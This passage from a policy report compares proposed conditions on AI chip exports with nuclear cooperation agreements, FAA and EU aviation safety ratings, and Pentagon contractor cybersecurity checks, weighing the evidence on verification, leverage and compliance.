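| Trager and colleagues | Licences to train and deploy frontier models | An international body, which assesses national regulators | Sales of AI products to members, and chip imports |
| O'Keefe | National safety rules for frontier models | A central organisation, other members and intelligence agencies | Frontier AI hardware and software |
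| Belfield | Compliance with an international agency's safeguards | The agency | Large orders of the most advanced chips |
| Burga | Chip features that can hamper forbidden training | BIS, using the chipmaker's evidence | The higher yearly limit |
| US licences and rules, 2024–2026 | None in the published terms | BIS, exporters and, in the unused data centre guidelines, outside assessors | Licences and future supply |
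| San Francisco Declaration | None | Nobody so far | Nothing |

### What a chip count reveals about a model

Critics can object that officials who know where every chip is still don't know how anyone trained a model. Chip counts do set an upper limit on its size. BIS's November 2026 rule lets a data centre supply Chinese companies with about 760 H100s' worth of computing power without a licence. At full speed those chips perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At a third of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a long training run, they would reach the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest in

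10²⁴ / (2.5 × 10¹⁷) = 4 million seconds, or about 46 days.

The same chips would need more than twelve years to train a model at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Belfield describes as the emerging standard. An inspector could therefore rule out a very large model at that site, unless the developer had split the training between several sites.

Regulators can't tell from the chip count what data the developer used or whether it tested the model for help with making weapons. Trager and colleagues propose to partly address this by having regulators check that a declared project ran on the declared hardware. O'Keefe is more doubtful, writing that nobody yet knows whether governments can verify such commitments at an acceptable cost, or how well the proposed hardware methods would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

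The objection is much weaker if the chips serve only as leverage, because an evaluator can test a finished model without knowing how many chips were used to train it. The supplier then needs access to the model, and a chip licence could require that access.

### Buying from Huawei, or downloading a model

The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would accept procedural demands to get better technology, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The think tank judged the US position particularly strong because China couldn't offer a comparable package of chips, models and cloud services at scale.

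China's offer has improved since then. On 30 November 2026, Huawei's cloud business began selling computing power from its Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Foreign companies can now rent Chinese AI computing without importing chips. In June, Huawei was also considering Ascend chips for Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026), and it plans to release the next generation, the Ascend 960, in 2027.

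Malaysia is the most important test so far. Its government was seriously evaluating Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) state AI project despite a US warning, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Сизов (2026) retells that story in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* and says that, if the plan goes ahead, Malaysia will be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia had announced no decision by 8 September. Two months later BIS began requiring licences for most advanced chips sold to Malaysia, which presumably made Huawei more attractive.

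These are still small inroads. The whole Malaysian project is worth about a tenth of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone imported, and Huawei still trails Nvidia's top chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A developer training the largest models would lose a lot by switching to Huawei, but a ministry that wants a national chatbot and control over its own data might lose very little.

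A recipient can also use an offer from Huawei to bargain without accepting it. When Huawei bid to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, the Trump administration began working on a rival bid, according to Сизов. A government competing for a sale has a reason to demand less, and it would probably drop model testing before the rules against passing chips to China, which matter more to its own security. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined. Belfield thought in 2024 that such an industry was years if not decades away.

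Recipients can also avoid conditions on training by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, instead of training their own. O'Keefe's plan formally covers this case because it applies to models deployed in a member country as well as those developed there, but a regulator would have to find out which models thousands of companies were running. The United States would also be asking for more than it requires at home, since its AI safety review excludes open-weight models, according to the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026).

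### The supplier's own record

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. It has no announced enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. A chip recipient could fairly ask why it should accept legal duties, under threat of losing its chips, when the companies selling the technology have only made a promise.

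Both plans address this in principle. Trager and colleagues would require exporting countries to earn certificates too, and O'Keefe's members would start by regulating their own developers. But both plans depend on the US government regulating its developers, which it hasn't done. Trager and colleagues presumed in 2023 that the leading AI countries would soon have licensing and liability rules. If certification required those rules, the United States might not qualify.

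The US does have some binding rules. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A US negotiator could ask chip recipients to adopt the same requirements, but that would be awkward while members of Congress are trying to override state AI laws.

A supplier can impose a standard that it doesn't follow itself if buyers want the product badly enough. Belfield notes that critics call the nuclear treaty unfair because it divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. A bigger problem may be practical. When BIS wrote its data centre guidelines, it could point to FedRAMP, a catalogue of controls and accredited assessors. Model testing has no binding federal equivalent, so officials would have to create a standard and find people able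 to judge whether it had been met.

### Commitments that are hard to check

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures of certification: paper compliance, and schemes that don't achieve their stated goals. When countries are certified, paper compliance can occur at two levels, because a company can mislead its regulator and the regulator can show the international body a law it rarely enforces.

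National certification would still have one advantage over foreign inspection. Malaysian officials who visited Megaspeed's affiliate had no legal basis for demanding its customers' names. If Malaysia needed a certificate to import chips, it would have a strong reason to pass a law letting officials demand such names, and outsiders could see both the law and any prosecutions under it.

How easily a company can fake compliance also depends on what it has promised. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but not whether the company follows it. A company that reports no incidents may have had none or may be hiding them. Test results are better evidence, because an independent evaluator with access to the model can repeat the tests. Anyone can repeat them on an open-weight model once its weights are public, but by then the developer can't take the model back.

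## Nuclear cooperation agreements

Nuclear trade, which O'Keefe and Belfield took as a model for AI, has come with conditions for decades. A country that wants American reactors or reactor fuel must first sign an agreement under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The agreement requires the country to accept international inspections and limits on what it does with the material, and gives the United States the right to demand the return of what it supplied. The United States has active agreements with 25 partners, counting the European Atomic Energy Community as one. Researchers still disagree about whether civilian nuclear trade has slowed or sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

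### What the United States asks for

*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine criteria for a US agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons. The country must let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material, including material that came from elsewhere. It may not use anything it receives for explosives or any other military purpose, and it needs US consent to pass any of it on. It must guard the material against theft, and inspections of what the United States supplied must never lapse.

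The recipient also needs US approval before it enriches or reprocesses the supplied material. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for power stations or bombs. The law does not require a country to give up these technologies altogether, although some American officials and members of Congress have wanted such a requirement.

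If the recipient tests a bomb or ends its IAEA agreement, the United States may demand the return of its material and equipment, along with any plutonium made with them. A used power reactor would be hard to ship back, so the more realistic threat is an end to fuel and parts. US law requires exports to stop in these cases and after a material breach of the cooperation agreement, but the president can waive this requirement.

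Signing an agreement does not guarantee supply, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate US agency, must still license exports of reactors and fuel. Most know-how is easier to export, since the Secretary of Energy can authorise its transfer without a section 123 agreement.

Since 1978 the United States has required countries that receive its nuclear exports to allow inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992. It became the norm for most of the United States' competitors, though this took 14 years and the group's guidelines are not binding. If the United States had been the only supplier with this condition, buyers could have avoided it by ordering elsewhere.

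### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors check a site's records against the nuclear material it holds. Suppose a storage site begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. Its records should show 110. If inspectors weigh the containers, test samples and find 109.5, they must judge whether measurement error could explain the half-kilogram difference. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras.

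The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors would quickly notice the loss of that much from a store of sealed containers, but a plant that dissolves used fuel is much harder to audit. If the plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Sokolski, a US nonproliferation analyst, warns that a country could misuse even a declared fuel-making plant without inspectors finding out in time. This is the main argument for limiting such plants as well as inspecting them.

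Accounting also covers only what a government declares. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards, but after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the programme ended after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1983 the CIA had found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and expected any bomb to depend on a reactor from abroad. Its analysts were watching the civilian route, and even perfect accounts at the declared sites would not have revealed the secret enrichment work.

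A discovery in Iraq and a similar one in North Korea led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, which they completed in 1997. A country that adopts it must report more, including its nuclear research and relevant imports. Inspectors can visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and can ask for access to undeclared sites to settle a question. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of uranium where someone has handled it.

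By September 2026 the Additional Protocol was in force in 146 countries, including 23 of the 25 US partners, all except Argentina and Brazil. Dozens of countries without a US agreement also adopted it, which weakens the case that American leverage explains the partners' adoption. Iran, at least, treated the extra inspections as its side of an exchange. It applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal and suspended it in 2021, three years after the United States withdrew from the deal.

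### Recipients that gave something up

South Korea and Taiwan offer the best evidence that pressure can change behaviour, because both had started weapons programmes. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant. American officials put its reactor financing and the wider alliance in doubt, and Seoul dropped the purchase in 1976. Taiwan promised that year to give up reprocessing but later resumed suspicious work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium.

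Taiwan kept its first promise only on paper, and it took an insider to expose this. Both governments also relied on the United States for their defence, so the threat to their nuclear supplies was only part of the pressure on them. A supplier that could withhold only reactors, or only chips, would have had less leverage.

The UAE accepted much stricter terms but gave up much less. Its 2009 agreement bars any enrichment or reprocessing on its territory and lets the United States end cooperation if the UAE breaks that rule. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before US exports could begin. American officials called the agreement "the gold standard". The UAE had not yet started building a power reactor, and it had no enrichment or reprocessing plants to give up. It signed the protocol a month before the agreement, perhaps to win the deal or perhaps because it had already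 decided to.

A few years after the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make nuclear fuel, Washington got a similar commitment from Taiwan, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused such terms and their talks stalled, while Vietnam got a softer deal. Vietnam's agreement, in force since 2014, only states an intention to buy fuel on the international market. The Emirates had no fuel plants to lose and Taiwan could hardly refuse, so their acceptance of the strictest terms looks more like a result of their circumstances than of persuasion.

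### India and Saudi Arabia

India got access without meeting the central condition. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2006 the US Congress exempted cooperation with India from some requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, and the US-India agreement took effect in December 2008.

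India kept its nuclear weapons but accepted conditions on its civilian industry. It may reprocess US-supplied fuel only in new national facilities under IAEA safeguards, and US officials may inspect those facilities' physical protection. It later signed an Additional Protocol, which critics call weak. The Bush administration had promised sales for American firms, but no US company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

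Saudi Arabia is the latest country to win softer terms. It refused for more than a decade to adopt the Additional Protocol or renounce enrichment, and the United States dropped both demands in the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will take effect in December.

In place of the protocol, a separate safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors access to "covered sites" at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Covered sites are those where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, concludes from the text that a uranium mine run by Saudi Arabia alone would not be covered, and that inspectors probably couldn't demand access to a suspected secret site, which is the gap that Iraq exposed.

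Under the agreement, the governments may also agree to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia to 5%, the level ordinary reactors use, after a two-year joint study, and to 20% after another study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

The Trump administration argues that the separate safeguards are an adequate substitute. Supporters add that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia under fewer checks, though neither has yet sold it enrichment technology. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the deal as the basis for a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". President Trump then made the deal conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel, although the text of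 the agreement has no such condition. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) says this demand throws the deal's future into doubt.

Softer terms for one country can also weaken another's commitment. The UAE may seek to revise its agreement if a neighbour gets more permissive terms from Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). South Korea's 2015 agreement allowed enrichment only with the approval of a joint commission, but in November 2025 Trump ended the long-standing US opposition to enrichment there.

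### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Inspections and promises may still not offset the risk created by the supplier's help. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds.

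Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), published in the same journal a year later. Kroenig's own research covers a narrower kind of help, enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs, and finds that states that receive it are more likely to acquire weapons. If most of the danger comes from that kind of help, an agreement that supplies reactors but withholds fuel-making plants carries much less risk, and the enrichment study in the Saudi deal matters more than the rest of it.

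Miller objects to using agreements as the measure because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. Miller instead recorded, for each country and year from 1954 to 2000, whether it had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
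|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

Under the wider definition the risk more than doubles, which seems to support Fuhrmann. But these percentages imply only about 15 programme starts in half a century, four of them in countries that were running or building a reactor. One of the four was Iran, where construction had stopped during the war with Iraq. Miller then controlled for wealth, industry and political conditions in nine models. Nuclear energy was associated with slightly lower odds of a weapons programme in seven of them, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine.

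With so few cases, the models could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. Of the 17 weapons programmes since 1954, four of the nine in countries with nuclear energy produced a weapon, compared with three of the eight in countries without it. Counting North Korea as a country with nuclear energy changes the rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Research reactors and training spread skills, while a power industry also brings foreign inspectors and dependence on foreign fuel. Miller left out research reactors because he wanted to study the effect of energy programmes, but a research reactor supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. His results are therefore reassuring about power stations but offer little evidence about the other help that section 123 agreements cover.

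Selection effects complicate both studies. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after they had started weapons programmes, so an interest in weapons may sometimes lead a country to seek civilian help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that suppliers mostly helped political friends, with very little sign that concern about weapons guided their choices. An ally with a dangerous neighbour may be more likely both to get help and to want a bomb, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the help.

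### Sanctions that never had to happen

Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of losing American trade and protection works mainly by deterring governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law. After that, states that depended on the United States mostly did not pursue nuclear weapons, while isolated regimes did. Sanctions therefore fell on the governments with the least to lose, and usually failed.

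In a hypothetical example, 20 governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other five start programmes, Washington sanctions them all, and one stops. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20%, although the threat or use of sanctions stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

The weakness of this argument is that a government that never wanted nuclear weapons looks the same as one that was deterred from seeking them. Miller compares countries statistically from 1950 to 2000 and closely studies South Korea and Taiwan, whose interest in nuclear weapons is well documented. The two cases are more persuasive than the statistics, but both governments were among the allies most dependent on the United States.

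Nuclear energy adds to this dependence because most power reactors need regular deliveries of enriched fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A supplier can therefore put pressure on a recipient long after the reactor is built. AI chips need no refuelling, so chip suppliers lack this source of leverage.

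### What chips lack

Inspectors can count chips as easily as fuel rods, but they learn much less from the count. If a state diverts enough plutonium, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains. Running a forbidden training job or serving a barred customer does not change the number of chips, and swabbing the walls would not reveal either one. Safeguards for chips would need records of how the chips were used, and it is usually the operator who keeps them.

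The IAEA is an international body with no reactors to sell, so a government can admit its inspectors without opening its sites to officials of a rival or a supplier. Even under the Saudi agreement, which Washington negotiated itself, the IAEA does the inspecting. Governments can still restrict inspectors' access, as Iran did in 2021. But the basic safeguards rest on the recipient's own agreement with the IAEA, so they continue if the United States loses interest or changes its terms. G42 had no publicly known equivalent agreement with an independent inspector when BIS dropped its licence requirement.

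## US ratings of foreign aviation regulators

The United States ties access to its aviation market to safety, whereas conditions on nuclear trade guard against bombs and theft and have little to do with running a reactor safely. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international standards. If a regulator falls short, the airlines it oversees can't add flights to the United States. Several governments have fixed problems at their regulators after a downgrade, but there is little evidence on whether the ratings prevented crashes. Trager and colleagues drew on the system for their plan to certify countries on AI.

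### What the assessors look at

The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose member countries agree on common rules for air transport. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates national regulators rather than individual airlines, so an airline with an excellent record can be penalized because its government employs too few inspectors.

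Assessors examine eight elements of a country's oversight:

- its aviation law
- its detailed operating regulations
- how it organises and funds the regulator
- the qualifications and training of its technical staff
- the guidance and tools it gives them
- how it licenses pilots and certifies airlines
- how it monitors them afterwards
- whether it resolves the safety problems it finds

The checklist has a section for each element and one for general information (FAA, 2022). The FAA asks the regulator to fill it in before the visit, and the assessors then verify the answers in the country. They give the regulator a written record of any failings and hold final discussions at least 15 days later, so it has some time to fix them. If it doesn't, the FAA puts the country in Category 2 (FAA, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, 2024).

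Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights, under closer surveillance, but can't add to or change them unless they hire aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline. US airlines also can't put their own flight codes on flights by the country's airlines, a common way of selling seats on a partner's aircraft. The country's government can ask for a new assessment when it thinks it has fixed the problems.

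### India, Mexico and Thailand

India nearly lost its Category 1 rating in 2009, when the FAA complained that its regulator was badly understaffed. The government quickly took several measures, and the cabinet committed to recruiting more than 500 people. India passed the next audit, but the regulator then went through four directors general and lost its focus, according to AviTrader's *FAA restores India's Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2015). The FAA found problems again in September 2013 and returned in December to check whether they had been fixed, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2014), the upper house of India's parliament. The FAA downgraded India on 31 January 2014. ch-aviation attributes the decision to poorly trained inspectors and a shortage of full-time officials to check how airlines fly.

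By the next audit, in December 2014, the remaining problems included training inspectors on some types of aircraft and monitoring foreign repair firms, according to India's Ministry of Civil Aviation. India presented its fixes on 30 and 31 March 2015 and regained Category 1 on 8 April. So India's earlier fixes had lasted about four years at most, though they satisfied the auditors at the time.

Mexico fell to Category 2 in May 2021, when the FAA found 12 problems with its oversight, according to Airways. The FAA then helped fix them by providing expertise under technical assistance agreements and sending teams of specialists several times, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). While Mexico was in Category 2, its three main airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% to about 27%, according to Argus'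 *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Mexico regained Category 1, the top rating, in September 2023 and still had it in April 2025, according to the list in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

Thailand took almost ten years to regain the FAA's top safety rating. The FAA downgraded it in 2015 over a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The Thaiger's *Thailand aviation upgraded to category 1, opening US flights* also lists gaps in Thai aviation law. An FAA reassessment that began in November 2024 still found 36 problems, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), a statement from the Thai regulator, CAAT. Thailand revised its technical and safety regulations under a corrective action plan,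 and the FAA accepted the corrections after discussions on 10–12 March 2025, according to *Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded* (2025), from Thailand's Public Relations Department. The FAA upgraded the country in April.

After nine years in Category 2, the country closed 36 findings in about four months. This speed suggests that many of the findings were procedural or that officials worked hardest once a new rating was close. It is too early to tell whether the changes will last.

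The difference in speed is probably due partly to how much each country stood to lose. Mexican airlines were losing share in a large market, and India had both new and established airlines that planned to expand. Thailand had no direct flights to the United States when it regained its rating, so the freeze had blocked only possible business. United, a US airline that the rating had never barred, ran the first direct service after that.

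### Audit scores and accidents

ICAO's own audits provide a second measure of oversight. Auditors ask each country standard questions in eight areas, from aviation law to accident investigation. Each unsatisfactory answer lowers the country's score, which ICAO calls its effective implementation. The average score in the 2022–2024 audits was 68.67%, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

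Countries scored lowest on resolving safety problems (57.14%), monitoring airlines and other licence holders (63.07%) and having qualified technical staff (63.21%). All three need people and money every year, whereas a law only has to be passed once. ICAO can confirm a new law or written procedure from documents, but it generally has to visit to confirm a change in practice.

ICAO's *USOAP Results* lets anyone look up a country's latest score. But a single score can't show how much India or Mexico improved after its downgrade, and ICAO can't force a government to act on what its auditors find.

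Some evidence suggests that better oversight is associated with fewer accidents. AeroSafety World (2007) describes an ICAO analysis that linked regions' accident rates to weak oversight. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, quotes a later ICAO report on the correlation between audit scores and accident rates. But richer countries tend to have better airports and newer aircraft as well as better regulators, so the correlation doesn't show how many accidents better oversight would prevent.

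No published study appears to have tested whether the US ratings reduced accidents. Researchers have looked more at the economic cost. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) examines the effect of a 2019 downgrade on industry, not safety. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

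Accidents are too rare for such a test to work well in one country. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year, with one fatal accident per million flights. They would have two fatal accidents in an average decade, or one if a better regulator halved the risk. But even without any improvement, they would have a 41% chance of no more than one in a given decade.

The FAA points instead to improvement in the ratings. According to the Federal Register (2022), the agency's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the list of countries has also changed. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries whose airlines have had no US flights or codeshares for four years and whose regulators have had little contact with the agency. A country that gives up on the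 US market can therefore drop out of the statistics without fixing its deficiencies.

### The EU's ban list

The European Union uses a harsher penalty, a ban from its airspace. It drew up its first list in March 2006, after a series of fatal crashes and after one airline had evaded national bans by flying to neighbouring countries that still accepted it and taking its passengers onward by bus. The EU can ban a single airline or, if the regulator is at fault, every airline from a country. In April 2019 the list had 120 airlines, 114 of them from 16 countries.

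The main study of the effects of the EU's list of banned airlines is the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019), which draws on 44 interviews, 103 usable survey responses and three case studies. Most interviewees agreed that the list had pushed other countries to improve their laws and regulators. In Kazakhstan, air safety became a political priority for several years, until reforms led the EU to lift the ban.

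The study's design favours a positive verdict on the list. The Commission, which runs the list, was evaluating its own work, and 71 of the 103 survey responses came from EU governments and institutions. The three case countries (Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia) had all got off the list, so they offer no evidence on why a ban fails. Seven countries had got off by June 2018, but others had been on the list since 2006.

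The Commission also has figures from inspections of foreign aircraft at airports. The average ratio of findings fell 61%, from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018. However, there was no comparison group, and a ban lowers the average by itself because the worst airlines stop landing where most of the inspections take place. If nine airlines have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 8, the average is 1.7. Banning the tenth lowers it to 1, even though no airline has become safer.

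Countries improved their inspection results before they came off the list. This is partly to be expected, because the Commission uses those results to help decide which countries to remove.

The threat of a ban may have had more effect than the bans themselves. According to the Commission, only a limited fraction of its investigations led to a ban, often because the airline or its regulator fixed the problem first. Counting only the countries that stayed banned would understate the list's effect, just as counting only imposed sanctions understates the effect of threatening sanctions over nuclear programs. But the Commission doesn't estimate how many of those problems would have been fixed anyway.

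### Politics, checklists and poor countries

Critics can point to the timing of some ratings as a sign of political influence. The US Transportation Secretary announced India's upgrade in New Delhi, and an Indian ministry said in a statement quoted by Business Standard that the upgrade followed a series of meetings between President Obama and Prime Minister Modi. The US downgraded Russia in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

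Both cases had a technical basis. India's upgrade followed an audit and final discussions, although a friendly government may have found it easier to get a quick decision. In Russia's case, ICAO had raised its own formal safety concern because Russia was registering aircraft that were still on other countries' registers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2023). A second body that applies the same standard makes a purely political rating easier to spot, although the FAA can still choose when to assess a country.

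A published checklist also lets a government see exactly what to fix, but the changes may not last after it passes an audit, as India's first repair shows. The best safeguards against this are that the checklist covers monitoring and staffing as well as laws, and that the FAA returned to India. However, the FAA took four years to return, and airlines kept the benefits of Category 1 throughout.

Poor countries can fall outside the US system because the FAA rates only countries with airlines that serve, or want to serve, the US market. The FAA says it has authority only over flights serving that market. The EU list can cover any foreign airline, wherever it flies, but a ban may leave the airline with less money for repairs because insurers charge more and passengers go elsewhere. Some people the Commission interviewed feared that airlines would not survive. The Commission says that it doesn't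 demand more than international standards already do, and that the EU's aviation safety agency gives affected countries technical help.

Werfelman (2009) quotes another complaint, that nobody knew the criteria for getting on the EU list. The regulation did set out criteria, and the EU has since refined them, according to Damiani's *European Commission has only twice amended regulatory framework*. Airlines can also reply to the evidence and ask for a hearing before the EU decides.

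### What chip conditions lack

| Feature | Aviation ratings | Conditions on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | ICAO's standards, which member countries adopted together | US standards for security, and none for AI safety practice |
| Repeat assessment | New assessments when the FAA sees a risk or the country asks | Yearly checks in the unused data centre guidelines, and no published audits of G42 |
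| Published result | A category for each rated country, plus ICAO's scores | Licence terms and inspection results mostly secret |
| Clear way back | Written findings, a corrective action plan and reassessment on request | No stated route off the November 2026 list for countries such as Malaysia |

Thailand could work through its 36 findings because it knew the standard, and investors and airlines could see when it had succeeded. Malaysia has no such list of findings to close for access to AI chips, so it can't tell what else the US government would want it to do.

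The FAA assesses foreign regulators against standards set by ICAO, which governments founded in 1944, almost half a century before the first US assessments. A country that accepts an FAA visit therefore helped to write the rules it is judged by. The US government can change the rules for chip recipients without their agreement.

The United States has also been able to downgrade friendly countries such as India, Mexico, Malaysia and Thailand, because the penalty, a freeze on new flights, does limited damage and is easy to reverse. BIS could do something similar by letting a recipient keep and service its chips but not buy more until it had fixed specific problems. This would affect a data centre company only mildly at first, but more severely with each new generation of chips.

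## Cybersecurity requirements for US defence contractors

The US Defense Department has mostly taken its contractors' word for how well they protect its data, whereas the FAA sends assessors abroad to check what a regulator says about itself. King's *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC* reports that contractors holding sensitive military information have had to meet 110 security requirements since 31 December 2017. Companies that ignore the requirements put their defence contracts at risk. The list, NIST SP 800-171, comes from the same institute as the catalogue behind BIS's data centre guidelines. When government assessors examined 220 contractors, three quarters fell short. The Pentagon planned to send private assessors to about 40,000 companies, but suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before its main deadline.

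### How a company scores itself

The requirements protect "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but the government still wants guarded. One requirement is multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits private assessors for the Pentagon, rates it as the most useful control against the attacks that contractors report. A company can write a policy on it in an afternoon, but to find out whether staff follow the policy, an assessor has to look at the login settings and watch people sign in.

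Every company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it hasn't met, including five for each of the most critical ones, according to the consultancy ITG. The lowest possible score is −203. A company that missed only ten of the 110 requirements would score 60 if all ten were among the most critical.

Contractors mostly get no credit for partly meeting a requirement. A company that installs security updates promptly on 95 of its 100 computers would probably lose all the points for that requirement. DIBCAC (2020), the Defense Department's own team of cybersecurity assessors, describes three ways to score a contractor. In a basic assessment, the contractor scores itself. In a medium one, officials read its documents and discuss them with its staff. A high assessment is the only one in which officials watch staff at work to see whether the controls work.

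Most scores come from basic assessments, which contractors do themselves. The Cyber AB had to meet the same standard and admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because the IT staff who do the scoring are reporting their own shortcomings to their bosses. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessors, but its admission is more believable because it makes the organisation look bad.

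### What the checks found

The DoD Office of Inspector General found problems early. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), it picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and tested the controls at nine. The sample wasn't random, so it can't give a failure rate for the industry. But by 2023 the office had published five audits on contractors' inconsistent use of the controls.

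One of the five, from 2022, found that the officials who manage contracts hadn't verified compliance. The DoD Office of Inspector General urged the department to direct them to use their existing authority. A newer rule on assessments didn't apply to existing contracts, so weaknesses under those contracts could have gone unnoticed.

The best estimate of how many companies actually complied comes from DIBCAC. Its experts assessed 220 contractors over about three years, and three quarters had to sign agreements to fix weaknesses, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. DIBCAC started with large companies, which can usually afford more security staff than small ones, so the pass rate across the industry was probably below 25%. But officials may have picked companies they were already worried about, in which case the industry's rate could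 be higher.

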